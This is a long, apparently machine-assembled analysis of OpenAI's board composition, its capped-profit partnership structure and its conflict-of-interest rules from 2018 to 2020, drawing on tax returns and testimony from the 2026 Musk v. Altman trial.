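Musk did not claim in the lawsuit that his colleagues had voted him out, though he would have had good reason to complain if they had. The journal shows that they considered voting him out three months before he left and decided against it. There is also no sign that they threatened him with a vote in February. Brockman testified that he mainly felt "relief" when Musk left.

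### The end of the regular donations

Musk stopped his quarterly gifts before he left the board, but accounts differ on when. The judge wrote that he gave $5 million a quarter "from 2016 to 2017". Ortutay wrote that he gave his $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. According to Piedmont Exedra, the quarterly gifts ended in 2018.

The amounts suggest that Musk's quarterly gifts stopped in the middle of 2017. Of his $38 million, $12.7 million was rent for OpenAI's offices, which he paid until September 2020. The other $25.3 million equals about five quarterly payments of $5 million, whereas two full years of them would have come to $40 million. May 2017 could well be the date of his last quarterly gift, though not of his last contribution. If so, he had already missed a payment, or was about to, when the founders met in late August. Brockman testified that Musk withheld the money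 to make the others accept his terms.

OpenAI announced in February 2018 that Musk would "continue to donate and advise". He kept paying the rent on its offices, and these payments came to just under $10 million after he resigned. Semafor's sources were therefore wrong that his payments stopped when he left, although OpenAI had lost the money it needed for research, as they said. The offices also housed Musk's company Neuralink.

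### The board of four

The four remaining directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karnofsky. The first three were founders of OpenAI and could win any vote if they agreed. Karnofsky had neither helped to found OpenAI nor worked there. His vote could still matter if the founders disagreed, because he and Altman could block anything Brockman and Sutskever wanted.

The 2018 return lists Brockman and Sutskever as working 40 hours a week each, Altman 10 and Karnofsky 3, though such figures are usually rough estimates. Brockman and Sutskever, the two directors who knew most about OpenAI's work, were also in charge of it.

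Altman also became president. The California registration form that OpenAI (2017) filed lists Clark as president, and the 2018 tax return lists Altman. Semafor describes this as Altman stepping into a power struggle before Musk resigned. The tax return doesn't show whether he took the title before or after Musk left, because it covers all of 2018 and OpenAI filed it the following year. The title gave him no extra vote, but it let him chair the board's meetings and call special ones alone.

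Brockman also had a new title. The same return calls him "Chairman and Co-Founder" in a passage about his testimony to Congress, although the 2016 bylaws did not provide for a chair. OpenAI had started with two co-chairs, and within two years of Musk's departure it was using the title for Brockman, who led its engineering.

The February announcement said that OpenAI would add another director "soon" and expand the board further over time.

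## The outside directors recruited after Musk left

Musk's departure left four people on the board. By March 2019, four more who did not work for OpenAI had joined them: Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Sue Yoon and Tasha McCauley. Brockman had suggested D'Angelo and Hoffman to Musk in January 2018. It is much less clear how OpenAI found Yoon and McCauley, and no announcement of either appointment has surfaced.

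### Brockman's list

OpenAI removed the names of Brockman's six candidates when it published his email of 31 January 2018, but the names came out during the lawsuit. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk said Gabe Newell gets 'two thumbs up from me'* lists them as Hoffman, Gabe Newell, D'Angelo, Jed McCaleb, Herb Allen and Terah Lyons. Brockman called them his top suggestions from "the people we've been talking to".

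The names come from the email's "fundraising" section. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that such people were very keen to invest. Most of the candidates had money or knew people who did. Newell ran the video-game company Valve, McCaleb had co-founded the cryptocurrency networks Ripple and Stellar, and Allen was presumably the head of the investment bank Allen & Company. The exception was Lyons, who ran the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group that studies AI's effects on society.

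Musk replied the next day that "Reid, Gabe and Adam are two thumbs up from me" and that he didn't know the others well enough yet. He was still a director when he approved of Hoffman and D'Angelo, but he had left by the time the board elected them.

Newell never became a director, although he gave far more in 2018 than most donors. According to an email from 23 April that year, he donated $20,008,279, about 40% of all the contributions on OpenAI's 2018 tax return. The amount is so close to the anonymous $20 million pledge OpenAI received in 2018 that he is more likely to be that donor than Open Philanthropy is. In return he seems to have got a place on an "informal advisory board", which had no vote and no other members at the time. He may not have wanted more than that.

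### Adam D'Angelo

D'Angelo joined on 24 April 2018, according to Loeber, two months after OpenAI said it would add another director "soon". The tax return for 2018 also lists him. Of the four start dates, only his includes the day.

Adam D'Angelo was an engineer who had become a chief executive. He left his job as Facebook's chief technology officer in 2008 and co-founded Quora, a website where people answer each other's questions, in June 2009. The encyclopedia entry *Adam D'Angelo* reports that he put $20 million of his own money into Quora's $50 million funding round in 2012. He was also an early investor in Instagram. D'Angelo could follow a technical argument and knew how to run a large website, but he was not an AI researcher, so Sutskever was still the only one on the board.

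D'Angelo's clearest tie to Altman was through Y Combinator, which Altman was running when Quora joined its start-up programme in 2014. D'Angelo also had a business connection to a donor, Dustin Moskovitz, who funded Karnofsky's employer. The two had worked together at Facebook, and D'Angelo was an early investor in Asana, the software company Moskovitz started afterwards. Nothing in Brockman's email suggests that Moskovitz or Karnofsky put D'Angelo forward, and Silicon Valley is small enough that most candidates would have had a similar connection.

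Adam D'Angelo was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023, so this evidence is not enough to conclude that he was loyal to Altman.

Loeber argues that D'Angelo should have left the board when he began working on Poe, a chatbot platform that used OpenAI's technology and competed with it. That is a reasonable complaint about 2023, but Poe did not exist in the years covered here. As far as anyone has shown, Quora did not compete with OpenAI in 2018 or buy anything important from it.

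### Reid Hoffman

Hoffman told Fortune (2023) that he "helped Sam and Elon and others set it up", and then joined the board. A Reuters report in Malay Mail (2023) describes him as having "invested in and advised" OpenAI since 2015. In the early years "invested" must mean "donated", because a charity has no shares to sell. OpenAI announced in February 2018 that he was "significantly increasing his contribution", but didn't give the amount.

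Reid Hoffman was already rich and well connected when he joined the board. He had been an executive vice president of PayPal and a member of its founding board. In 2003 he co-founded the professional networking site LinkedIn, which he led for its first four years. He joined the venture capital firm Greylock in 2009, according to his U.S. Department of Defense biography.

Hoffman's interest in AI came from Musk, whom he knew from PayPal. In a 2023 interview with Newcomer, *This Kicked Off With a Dinner With Elon Musk Years Ago*, Hoffman recalled Musk telling him about ten years earlier that he needed to dive into the subject. Hoffman had also at least met Altman by 2011. A photograph in Fortune (2025) shows the two men that year at Allen & Company's conference in Sun Valley, when Altman was running a start-up called Loopt.

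Hoffman was close to both co-chairs when they fell out, which probably helps explain why he was first on Brockman's list and why Musk approved. Musk later sued Hoffman along with Altman.

Hoffman's job at Greylock created a potential conflict of interest, because as an OpenAI director he could help the start-ups he backed get its technology before their rivals. He told Fortune that start-ups asked him for special access and that while he was on the board he answered, "I can't help you." The problem was small at first, since OpenAI had nothing to sell and reported no revenue from services in 2018. It grew after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in June 2020 and began letting other companies build products on its models.

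When he left in 2023 to avoid such conflicts, he wrote that OpenAI and its board had been "very careful to monitor and avoid any conflicts to date", NECN reported. He may be right, but his own interests were among those that needed monitoring.

His seat on Microsoft's board was a more serious conflict. He joined that board in March 2017, judging by a headline in Fortune, though the Defense Department's biography mentions the seat in the same sentence as Microsoft's 2016 purchase of LinkedIn. So he owed a duty to Microsoft's shareholders before he took on a duty to OpenAI's charitable purpose. Under OpenAI's bylaws, sitting on both boards made him an interested director in any contract between the two, even if he had no money at stake. The rule became much more important in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion.

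The overlap also made him useful. In *Behind OpenAI Meltdown, Valley Heavyweight Reid Hoffman Calmed Microsoft Nerves*, Mascarenhas describes him as an informal emissary between the two companies at critical points in their history. It's unclear whether OpenAI wanted him for this role in early 2018. In his email, Brockman presents Hoffman as someone who could help raise money, which Hoffman had already shown he could do.

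### Sue Yoon

Very little is known about Yoon's time on the board. According to Loeber, her LinkedIn profile gives her term as September 2018 to November 2019, and the tax returns for both years list her. She was not on Brockman's list. The directors in office must have elected her, but it isn't known which of them proposed her or whether she knew any of them beforehand.

Her job at the time is also uncertain. Loeber found that she had been at First Round, a venture capital firm, as an "entrepreneur in residence", a post that usually gives someone time to develop an idea for a company. Within months of joining the board she was leading robotics projects at Google. An undated profile, me.sh's *Sue Yoon*, adds that she studied accounting and international business economics at Penn State and later became a director of machine learning infrastructure at Google. The profile reads like promotional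 copy, so it is weak evidence, but it broadly fits Loeber's account of her career.

If Loeber's dates are right, Yoon worked for Google while she was a director of OpenAI. That would have been awkward because the founders had started OpenAI largely as a counterweight to Google's DeepMind. OpenAI had also said in February 2018 that Musk was leaving to avoid a conflict with Tesla's work on AI, and Google was a far stronger competitor than Tesla. A conflict of interest might explain why Yoon stayed little more than a year, but neither she nor OpenAI seems to have publicly given a reason.

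She probably knew something about machine learning from her work, but her later post at Google shows only what she knew by the time she took it. Her accounting degree would have suited her to the board's finance committee, which approved the tax returns, but the returns don't list the committee's members.

### Tasha McCauley

McCauley joined in November 2018, according to Piedmont Exedra, whose reporter was in court in 2026 when Musk's lawyers played parts of McCauley's video deposition. Loeber had found nothing about when or how she joined. The 2018 tax return lists her but doesn't show which month she joined.

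Piedmont Exedra calls her a tech entrepreneur and AI educator. She had co-founded Fellow Robots, which made robots for shops, and was later chief executive of GeoSim Systems, which built 3D maps of cities. Her experience was in products that relied on AI rather than in AI research.

She was the only one of the four who testified about what she thought of OpenAI when she joined. She said she was "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure and believed it would "resist pressure from investors". An ordinary charity has no investors, so she probably already knew about the plan for a company. The structure could work only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed, and she testified that the directors came to have "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Those doubts led to the events of 2023 and don't show what she thought of him in 2018.

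Who proposed McCauley has attracted more attention than who proposed the others, because of her ties to effective altruism. In November 2023 she was on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group funded mostly by Open Philanthropy. So was Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who had joined OpenAI's board in 2021. Loeber thought this made their votes too predictable, and noted that McCauley was apparently meant to be an independent director.

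These posts are poor evidence of why OpenAI chose her. The Centre was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until 2021, and a seat on its advisory board in 2023 doesn't show what McCauley's connections were five years earlier. Scott Alexander, who is close to the movement and writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote in November 2023, "I'm not sure how Tasha McCauley got her seat" (indexed in Scene Wiki's *Tasha McCauley*).

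Karnofsky is the obvious guess, since he had a vote and was the only director whose job was in effective altruism. But OpenAI might also have wanted someone who understood robots. It spent part of 2018 training a human-like robot hand to manipulate objects, and it had just elected Yoon, who was about to lead robotics projects. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

### Checking the dates against the tax return

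Hoffman's start date is the hardest to settle, because his LinkedIn profile gives March 2018 but that year's return omits him. He had joined by 11 March 2019, when an OpenAI blog post listed him as a director.

The return is stronger evidence for the later date than it first appears, because Chris Clark signed it on 15 November 2019, eight months after the blog post. By then OpenAI's staff should have known that Hoffman was on the board. They might have left him out because he joined after the end of 2018, in which case the date in his profile could be wrong by a year.

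But whoever prepared the return was careless. Siviq's copy lists Yoon as working 20 hours a week for a related organisation and D'Angelo as working two, the same figures that the 2016 return gave for Clark and Levy. Musk's and Altman's hours, zero and five, are also the same in both years. OpenAI evidently reused an old list, putting Yoon's name in Clark's row and D'Angelo's in Levy's without changing the hours. Yoon almost certainly had no half-time job at a related organisation, and someone updating an old list this way could easily have forgotten to add a row for Hoffman.

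The return reports eight voting directors, six of them independent. Eight people are ticked as directors, but one is Musk, who had left in February. If the preparer counted the ticks, the total wrongly includes him. If the total is right, an eighth director's name is missing, presumably Hoffman's. The independent count doesn't settle which is correct, because Musk and Hoffman were both outsiders and it would be six either way.

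Other evidence slightly favours 2018. OpenAI stated on the return that it had made no significant changes to its governing documents since filing its previous return. If Hoffman joined in early 2019, he was the eighth director, and the members would have needed to raise the bylaws' limit of seven at about that time. If he joined in March 2018, McCauley was the eighth, and the members could have raised the limit before OpenAI filed its previous return, probably in late 2018. However, OpenAI answered other questions about its governance incorrectly on these forms.

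March 2018 is therefore more likely than not. It also fits Brockman's list in January and Hoffman's larger donation in February. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence against it, since Yoon and McCauley also joined without one.

### When the founders lost their majority

The date affects how long Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could win a vote by themselves. The table gives their share of the votes in each case, using the best available dates for the other recruits.

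| End of month | Founders' votes if Hoffman joined in March 2018 | Founders' votes if Hoffman joined in March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| March 2018 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
| April 2018 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| September 2018 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 6 |
| November 2018 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 7 |
| March 2019 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

They lost their majority in April 2018 if Hoffman was already a director, or in September if he was not. Either way, the outsiders had a majority by November.

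The recruits arrived while OpenAI was planning its profit-making company. In its counterclaims, OpenAI says that its board spent 2018 considering a new structure that could attract $10 billion. On 19 September that year, it formed SummerSafe, L.P., the partnership that became OpenAI LP. Yoon joined the board that month, and McCauley joined about two months later. By the time OpenAI announced the company in March 2019, the three founders needed at least two outside votes to pass anything with the full board present. The five outsiders could have blocked or outvoted them if they had agreed among themselves.

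## The board's powers and conflict rules under the capped-profit company, 2019 to 2020

OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP on 11 March, in a post by Brockman and Sutskever. They wrote that no existing legal structure they knew of would let OpenAI raise the billions it needed while serving its mission. Around 100 people worked for the new company. The nonprofit governed the company and kept some educational programmes and policy work.

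### Control through a general partner

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the proceeds but have little say in how it operates. At OpenAI the limited partners were the investors and employees.

The announcement describes the nonprofit itself as the general partner, but OpenAI's tax return for 2020 shows that the nonprofit controlled the partnership through a company it owned, OpenAI GP LLC. Owners usually set up such a company because a general partner is liable for the partnership's debts. OpenAI GP LLC probably existed from the start, since Siviq's data show that OpenAI already owned a subsidiary of this type in 2018.

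The nonprofit's directors could therefore decide what the partnership built, who managed it and whether it paid anyone a return, regardless of how much money the nonprofit put in or what share of the profits it could expect. An investor could supply a billion dollars without getting a vote on the nonprofit's board.

### The cap on returns

OpenAI agreed on a cap on returns with each limited partner in advance. For first-round investors, the cap was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. Returns above the cap went to the nonprofit. The table shows how this would have worked for a first-round investor who put in $10 million.

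| Return without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives from the excess |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |

The cap was generous. If the investor bought in when the whole partnership was worth $2 billion, and no later investors diluted the stake, the cap would cost the investor nothing until the partnership was worth more than $200 billion. That must have seemed remote for a company with no products. But OpenAI's value had reached $852 billion by the 2026 trial, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and by then OpenAI had given up the caps.

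Brockman and Sutskever expected that OpenAI, if it succeeded, would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. If they were right, most of the money would go to the nonprofit, and any increase in an investor's cap would reduce the nonprofit's share.

### The mission before profit

OpenAI LP's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of OpenAI's charter, whereas the managers of an ordinary company owe a legal duty to the company and its shareholders. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the obligation to the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The paperwork opened with a warning in a large purple box. The operating agreement, as quoted by Not For Private Gain, also provides that the company's duties to the mission "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

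These terms freed the directors more than they constrained them. If the board turned down a lucrative product because it was unsafe, investors would have had little basis for suing over the lost profit. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors got nothing. But if the board approved a lucrative product that harmed the mission, investors would have had no reason to complain, and it would have been up to the directors themselves or a state attorney general to object.

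Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's commitment to the mission was permanent but that the arrangement could change: "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

### Two rules for directors with stakes

The bylaws' older rule on interested directors allowed them to vote on contracts from which they might benefit. For the partnership, OpenAI announced two stricter rules:

- Only a minority of the directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time.
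- Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including any decision to pay investors or employees.

Soon after the announcement, the AI researcher Alex Irpan pointed out in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (2020) that the rules allowed directors to own part of the company, though only a minority of the board could do so. On a board of eight, up to three directors could have stakes, since four would be half.

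The voting rule clearly applies to payouts, but it is less clear which other decisions it covers. Releasing a model early or giving an investor an exclusive licence could set investors' interests against the mission just as directly. The announcement doesn't specify who determined whether a decision involved a possible conflict. If the full board did, directors with financial stakes could have taken part in deciding whether to exclude themselves from a vote.

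It is also unclear which document contained the rules. If OpenAI put them in the nonprofit's bylaws, a majority of the directors could have changed them without anyone else's approval. If they were in the partnership agreement, the investors might have had a say in any changes.

### The eight directors of 2020

Three of the eight directors at the end of 2020 worked for OpenAI. The table shows what is known about each director's links to stakes in OpenAI LP, and how OpenAI's voting rule and the tax return's definition of an independent director would have applied to them.

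| Director | Link to a stake in OpenAI LP | Could vote on payouts? | Independent on the tax return's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman (employee) | Held a stake | No | No |
| Ilya Sutskever (employee) | Almost certainly held a stake | Almost certainly not | No |
| Sam Altman (employee) | Indirect, through a Y Combinator fund | Only if indirect stakes didn't count | No |
| Reid Hoffman | His charitable foundation invested | Only if the foundation's stake didn't count as his | Probably |
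| Holden Karnofsky | None known of his own; his wife worked for OpenAI | Yes, if only his own stakes counted | Doubtful |
| Adam D'Angelo | None known | Yes | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | None known | Yes | Yes |
| Shivon Zilis | None known | Yes | Probably not, because of her pay |

OpenAI has said that Altman held no equity directly, and that his only interest was through a Y Combinator fund that made a small investment before he worked for OpenAI full-time. Hoffman's link was through his charitable foundation, which couldn't pass its investment gains on to him, so he didn't stand to get richer. But a large return would have given the foundation more to spend on causes he cared about, which he might reasonably have wanted.

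Whether OpenAI was following its own rule depended on how it treated these two links. If it counted only Brockman and Sutskever, two directors had stakes, which was within the limit. Adding either Hoffman or Altman would have made three, and adding both would have made four, which was too many. If OpenAI complied, it must have left out at least one of them. The most natural explanation is that it counted only stakes that directors held personally.

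On that reading, six directors, including the chief executive, could vote on payouts, and four votes would be a majority if all six took part. If every indirect link counted, including any stake held by Karnofsky's wife, only D'Angelo, McCauley and Zilis could vote, and two of them could decide whether investors got paid.

The rules also didn't cover directors' stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers drew attention at the 2026 trial to OpenAI's dealings with three companies in which Altman had a financial interest. These were Stripe, a payments company; Cerebras, an AI chipmaker; and Helion, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion.

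The bylaws' older rule did apply to such dealings. According to Local News Matters, Zilis testified that when OpenAI considered a large energy agreement with Helion during her time on the board, Altman and Brockman disclosed their interests in Helion and didn't vote. She was still uneasy, because the deal seemed to come "super out of left field" and Helion had not shown that its technology worked on a large scale. Even when abstaining from a vote, the chief executive could still influence which deals reached the board.

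### The tax return's count of independent directors

Under the tax return's definition, directors are not independent if they are employed by the charity or a related organisation, or if they earn more than $10,000 from either for other work, not counting reasonable fees for serving on the board. The definition also excludes certain lenders and some directors with relatives on the payroll.

ProPublica's summaries of the 2017 and 2019 returns list the directors but don't include OpenAI's counts. For those years, the table uses the people who were probably on the board in December.

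| Year | Voting directors | Independent directors |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5 reported | 4 reported |
| 2017 | 5, judging by the names | At most 3 |
| 2018 | 8 reported | 6 reported |
| 2019 | 7, judging by the names | At most 4 |
| 2020 | 8 reported | 4 reported |

The number of independent directors in 2017 could be as low as two. At the end of that year OpenAI owed $3,006,575 to one or more insiders, according to Siviq. The form doesn't identify the lender, but Altman had lent the charity money the year before. If he was the lender again, only Musk and Karnofsky could have qualified as independent.

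Brockman and Sutskever were the only directors on the payroll in 2018, so the six counted as independent must be all the others, including Altman. He was the charity's president, but it didn't pay him, and an unpaid president can count as independent under this definition. The six must also include Karnofsky, although his wife joined the staff that year.

By 2020 the number of independent directors had fallen to four, mostly because of payments to directors. OpenAI LP paid Altman $55,108 that year, which disqualified him, and the nonprofit paid Zilis $200,000. Yoon had also left. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI counted Hoffman, Karnofsky, D'Angelo and McCauley, and excluded Zilis and its three employees. If so, it may have been wrong to count Karnofsky, because a close relative's pay from the partnership matters as well as pay from the charity. OpenAI may instead have excluded him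 and counted Zilis, treating her $200,000 as a director's fee.

Altman's case shows that the two tests could give different results. In 2018 he apparently counted as independent on the tax return while acting as president. In 2020 he no longer counted as independent, but under a narrow reading of OpenAI's own rule he could still vote on payouts to investors and to his colleagues.

### Ties that neither test covered

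A director could pass both tests and still find it hard to oppose Altman. D'Angelo's company had gone through Y Combinator while Altman ran it, and Hoffman had known Altman for years. Neither test covered these relationships, because they involved no stake in OpenAI LP and no payment from OpenAI.

The tax definition considers family ties only when they involve money, and a director whose best friend runs the charity can still count as independent. OpenAI's announced rule on stakes doesn't mention relatives. This was an obvious gap because the company offered equity to its staff, and a director married to an employee would usually share that wealth.

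Donors can also count as independent on the tax return, however much they give. Hoffman's gifts did not disqualify him, and Karnofsky's position at Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million, did not disqualify him either. Neither test covers whether two directors depend on the same donor outside OpenAI. Directors who worked for a competitor could also pass, as Yoon might have while she was at Google.

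OpenAI answered "No" on its 2020 return when asked whether any directors, officers or key employees had a family or business relationship with one another. The answer may be correct, because the form defines these relationships narrowly. But Altman and Chris Clark, OpenAI's chief operating officer, also worked together at another charity, which appears to be OpenResearch, the former YC Research. ProPublica's data list Altman as a director and Clark as president. The charity paid David Lansky, OpenAI's general counsel, $101,833 in 2020.

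### What the board decided

The board's biggest decision was to create the partnership. OpenAI had registered it under another name in September 2018, so the directors had at least six months to discuss the terms before the announcement. Neither the announcement nor the tax returns record how anyone voted. Musk, who had left the board by then, considered investing but declined, saying he was "supportive in spirit", according to documents that OpenAI's lawyer raised with Zilis at the trial.

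The board also had the power to choose the company's chief executive. OpenAI named Altman to the post in the March 2019 announcement but presented this as a small change. In a comment quoted by TechCrunch, OpenAI said that Sutskever and Brockman were leading research and technology, with Altman "helping out on other aspects of management", and that "this isn't much of a shift internally".

That was probably how it felt to people who had worked with Altman since 2015. But it was an important change for the board, because the most prominent remaining founder now ran the company he was supposed to help oversee. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the directors considered anyone else. They may have thought it unnecessary, since Altman was already president of the charity.

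In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider and preferred partner for selling its technology. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, which made him an interested director under OpenAI's bylaws. That seat would not have excluded him under OpenAI's new rule on stakes, because being a director of an investor is not the same as holding a stake.

Brockman and Sutskever had a different conflict, because they held stakes in the partnership and could benefit from an investment that helped it grow. They also best understood how badly OpenAI needed Microsoft's computers. If the new rule covered the deal, they should have left the vote to directors who knew less about its technical value. OpenAI published nothing at the time about whether they did.

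The most detailed evidence of checks before the investment concerns Microsoft. According to Local News Matters, its chief technology officer and head of corporate development testified that Microsoft did a lot of due diligence before investing and found no agreement with Musk that prevented OpenAI from having a profit-making company. Microsoft was protecting its own money, and the testimony doesn't show whether OpenAI's directors examined the price, the licence or the risk of depending on one supplier.

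In March 2019 OpenAI said it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", but by the middle of 2020 it was letting selected developers build products on GPT-3. OpenAI told the tax authorities that it reviewed every such product before launch to check that it met the guidelines. Staff, rather than directors, probably did these reviews.

In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, and on 24 September Musk complained that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, he testified that he meant it, but that Altman, the chief executive, then reassured him that OpenAI was still following its mission and was free to release its technology to the public. This is weak evidence about the board, since Musk was no longer on it and the reassurance came from the chief executive.

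The nonprofit also gave $10 million to the charity UBI Charitable in 2020. The grant was 77% of the nonprofit's spending that year and equal to almost a third of its net assets at the start of the year. "UBI" presumably stands for universal basic income, regular cash payments to everyone. OpenResearch was studying the idea at the time, so the grant probably supported its work.

Such a grant could fit OpenAI's purpose, because people might need another source of income if AI took their jobs. But Altman had long been interested in basic income and was a director of OpenResearch, so the other directors should have examined the grant carefully. OpenAI's stake rule did not cover it, because it did not involve anyone's share of the partnership. The 2020 return lists the grant's purpose only as "Support".

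### How closely the directors checked

The outside directors spent little time on OpenAI. The 2020 return lists Hoffman, Karnofsky, D'Angelo and McCauley at three hours a week each, and Zilis at ten. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever each worked 40 hours a week for the nonprofit and the partnership combined. Even if the outside directors worked twice the reported hours, they would have depended on these three insiders for most of what they knew about OpenAI.

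OpenAI had a written conflict-of-interest policy that required directors and officers to disclose their interests every year. It described only light enforcement, in which the chief operating officer, Clark, reminded everyone of the policy annually and answered their questions. OpenAI's *Schedule O* for 2018 has almost the same wording, so OpenAI apparently didn't change this routine after it created the partnership. Clark was poorly placed to challenge the directors because he was an employee and they controlled his pay.

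The 2020 return contains several other clues about the board's habits:

- OpenAI reported keeping records of board meetings, but not of meetings of committees that could act for the board. It also said that a committee of disinterested directors set executives' pay and that it documented those decisions. Both could be true if the full board gave final approval.
- It had no written policy for whistleblowers. An employee who thought executives were misleading the board had no formal procedure for saying so.
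- It had no written policy on joint ventures, even though its main activity was now a partnership with private investors.

OpenAI had no joint venture policy but said it had taken "extensive steps" to protect its charitable status. It controlled the general partner, gave charitable purposes priority over profit and barred the partnership from activities that would endanger the tax exemption. Any contract between the partnership and the charity had to be at least as favourable to the charity as one between unrelated parties. These protections are substantial and probably mattered more than a separate policy would have.

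Financial oversight improved somewhat. For 2018, when it had $50 million in revenue, OpenAI reported no independent audit and no committee to oversee one. The same return compares its figures with "audited" statements, so those answers may be mistakes. For 2020 it reported both an audit and a committee, according to Siviq's data. The partnership also repaid the nonprofit $3.9 million that year for shared staff and facilities, so someone was tracking what the two organisations owed each other.

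The records show that OpenAI had the basic procedures of a responsible charity, but they contain no example from 2019 or 2020 of the directors rejecting or changing a major proposal. Boards often settle disagreements before a formal vote, so this doesn't prove that the directors approved everything automatically. McCauley later testified to growing doubts about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the company, but Piedmont Exedra's account doesn't date those doubts to her first two years.

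### What lawyers and scholars made of the design

Lawyers who specialise in nonprofits had few objections to the structure itself. The Associated Press reported that they generally agreed OpenAI had "gone to great lengths" to comply with the rules. But some wondered whether it had become too large and ambitious for a charity working with private investors. They also questioned how much of its work served the charitable purpose, and whether insiders were benefiting in ways the law forbids.

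Supporters of nonprofit control put more weight on the safeguards. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI adopted them in 2019 to ensure that its charitable mission still took priority once it began raising private capital. On this view, the general partner's control and the limits on investors were conditions of having a company at all, so OpenAI could not simply remove them when it wanted more money.

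The main critic at the 2026 trial was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who testified for Musk. He told the jury that a nonprofit's directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. He said they don't manage the organisation themselves, but they must oversee those who do. One of their most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, and dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission.

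Assuming that the facts Musk's lawyer gave him were true, Schizer concluded that OpenAI had departed from normal nonprofit practice in several ways. His examples came from after 2020 and included a model that OpenAI allegedly released without a safety review, and deals in 2023 and 2025 in which, he said, the nonprofit gave up a lot of value without properly assessing what it got in return. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour. He had never been an expert witness before, but he had run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees.

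OpenAI answered with three experts. Musk's lawyers had tried to limit OpenAI to one expert on nonprofits, arguing that the testimony would be repetitive, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman* (2026). Peter Frumkin, who holds posts at Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania, was to describe a wider trend of nonprofits adding businesses to raise capital and attract staff. John Coates of Harvard Law School was to respond to Schizer on governance and deal structure.

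The third expert, Daniel Hemel of New York University, testified that it was "very much the norm" for large nonprofits to have profit-making affiliates, as AIChief's *NYU Law Prof David Hemel Takes Expert Witness Stand* reports. He said these affiliates were often much larger than the nonprofit, and cited Mozilla, whose corporation makes the Firefox browser. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* also compares OpenAI with Mozilla, and with the foundation behind the messaging app Signal.

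Mozilla is a good example against the view that a charity shouldn't control a large company. It is less useful for judging OpenAI's conflict rules, because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of the Mozilla Corporation. OpenAI needed its new voting rules because it had outside investors who expected a return, and some of its directors also had stakes.

Microsoft's lawyer, Randall Jackson, pointed out that the nonprofit's share of the company was now worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked Schizer whether there was any part of its mission it couldn't afford to pursue. Schizer replied that OpenAI could have had more money if the board had done its job.

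Schizer's standard would be hard to apply to the partnership's creation because it would require knowing what the charity's research, software and staff were worth to the new company, and what the directors thought these were worth when they agreed to the move. The 2020 return gives a price only for the $208,690 of assets that the nonprofit sold to OpenAI LP that year.

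## Shivon Zilis: from adviser to director

Shivon Zilis was the last person to join the board before the end of 2020. She had advised OpenAI since 2016 and started working for Elon Musk in 2017. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyers accused her of passing information to Musk after he left the board, and she denied it.

### An unpaid adviser

Zilis was an investor in AI companies. After Yale she worked at an AI incubator and a venture capital firm that specialised in the field, according to Local News Matters. She testified that at 13 she read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Ray Kurzweil's book about machines overtaking human intelligence, and went through it 10 to 15 times. She knew the business of AI better than most of the other outside directors, though nothing in her career suggests that she did AI research.

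Zilis had been friends with Greg Brockman since 2013, and in OpenAI's early days he offered her the job of chief operating officer. She didn't think the job made sense at a laboratory with no products, so she offered to advise OpenAI unpaid for ten hours a week. The 2016 tax return lists Chris Clark as chief operating officer, so Brockman probably made the offer early that year.

Zilis met Musk through OpenAI in 2016. They had what she called a "one-off" romantic encounter and then became friends, according to a CNN profile carried in Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). She later worked for him at SpaceX, Neuralink and Tesla, where she said she spent 80 to 100 hours a week finding and fixing bottlenecks. Musk called her a senior adviser and "chief of staff", but she rejected the second title.

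Zilis described her job as working on Musk's "entire AI portfolio: Tesla, Neuralink, and OpenAI", Lopatto (2026) reports in *Musk’s biggest loyalist became his biggest liability*. OpenAI was not Musk's company, but Zilis counted it among his projects, so from 2017 it was hard to separate her advice to OpenAI from her work for one of its directors. This mattered much more after Musk left the board and was no longer entitled to know what OpenAI was doing.

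### The go-between of 2017

Zilis carried messages between Musk's side and the other founders during the talks over a for-profit company. "Candidly they were kind of bad at speaking together sometimes," she testified, as quoted by Hinchliffe (2026) in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*. She also told Altman when Musk was "in a good headspace" for a conversation. According to The Washington Post, court records show that the other founders relied on her to relay their views once communication became strained.

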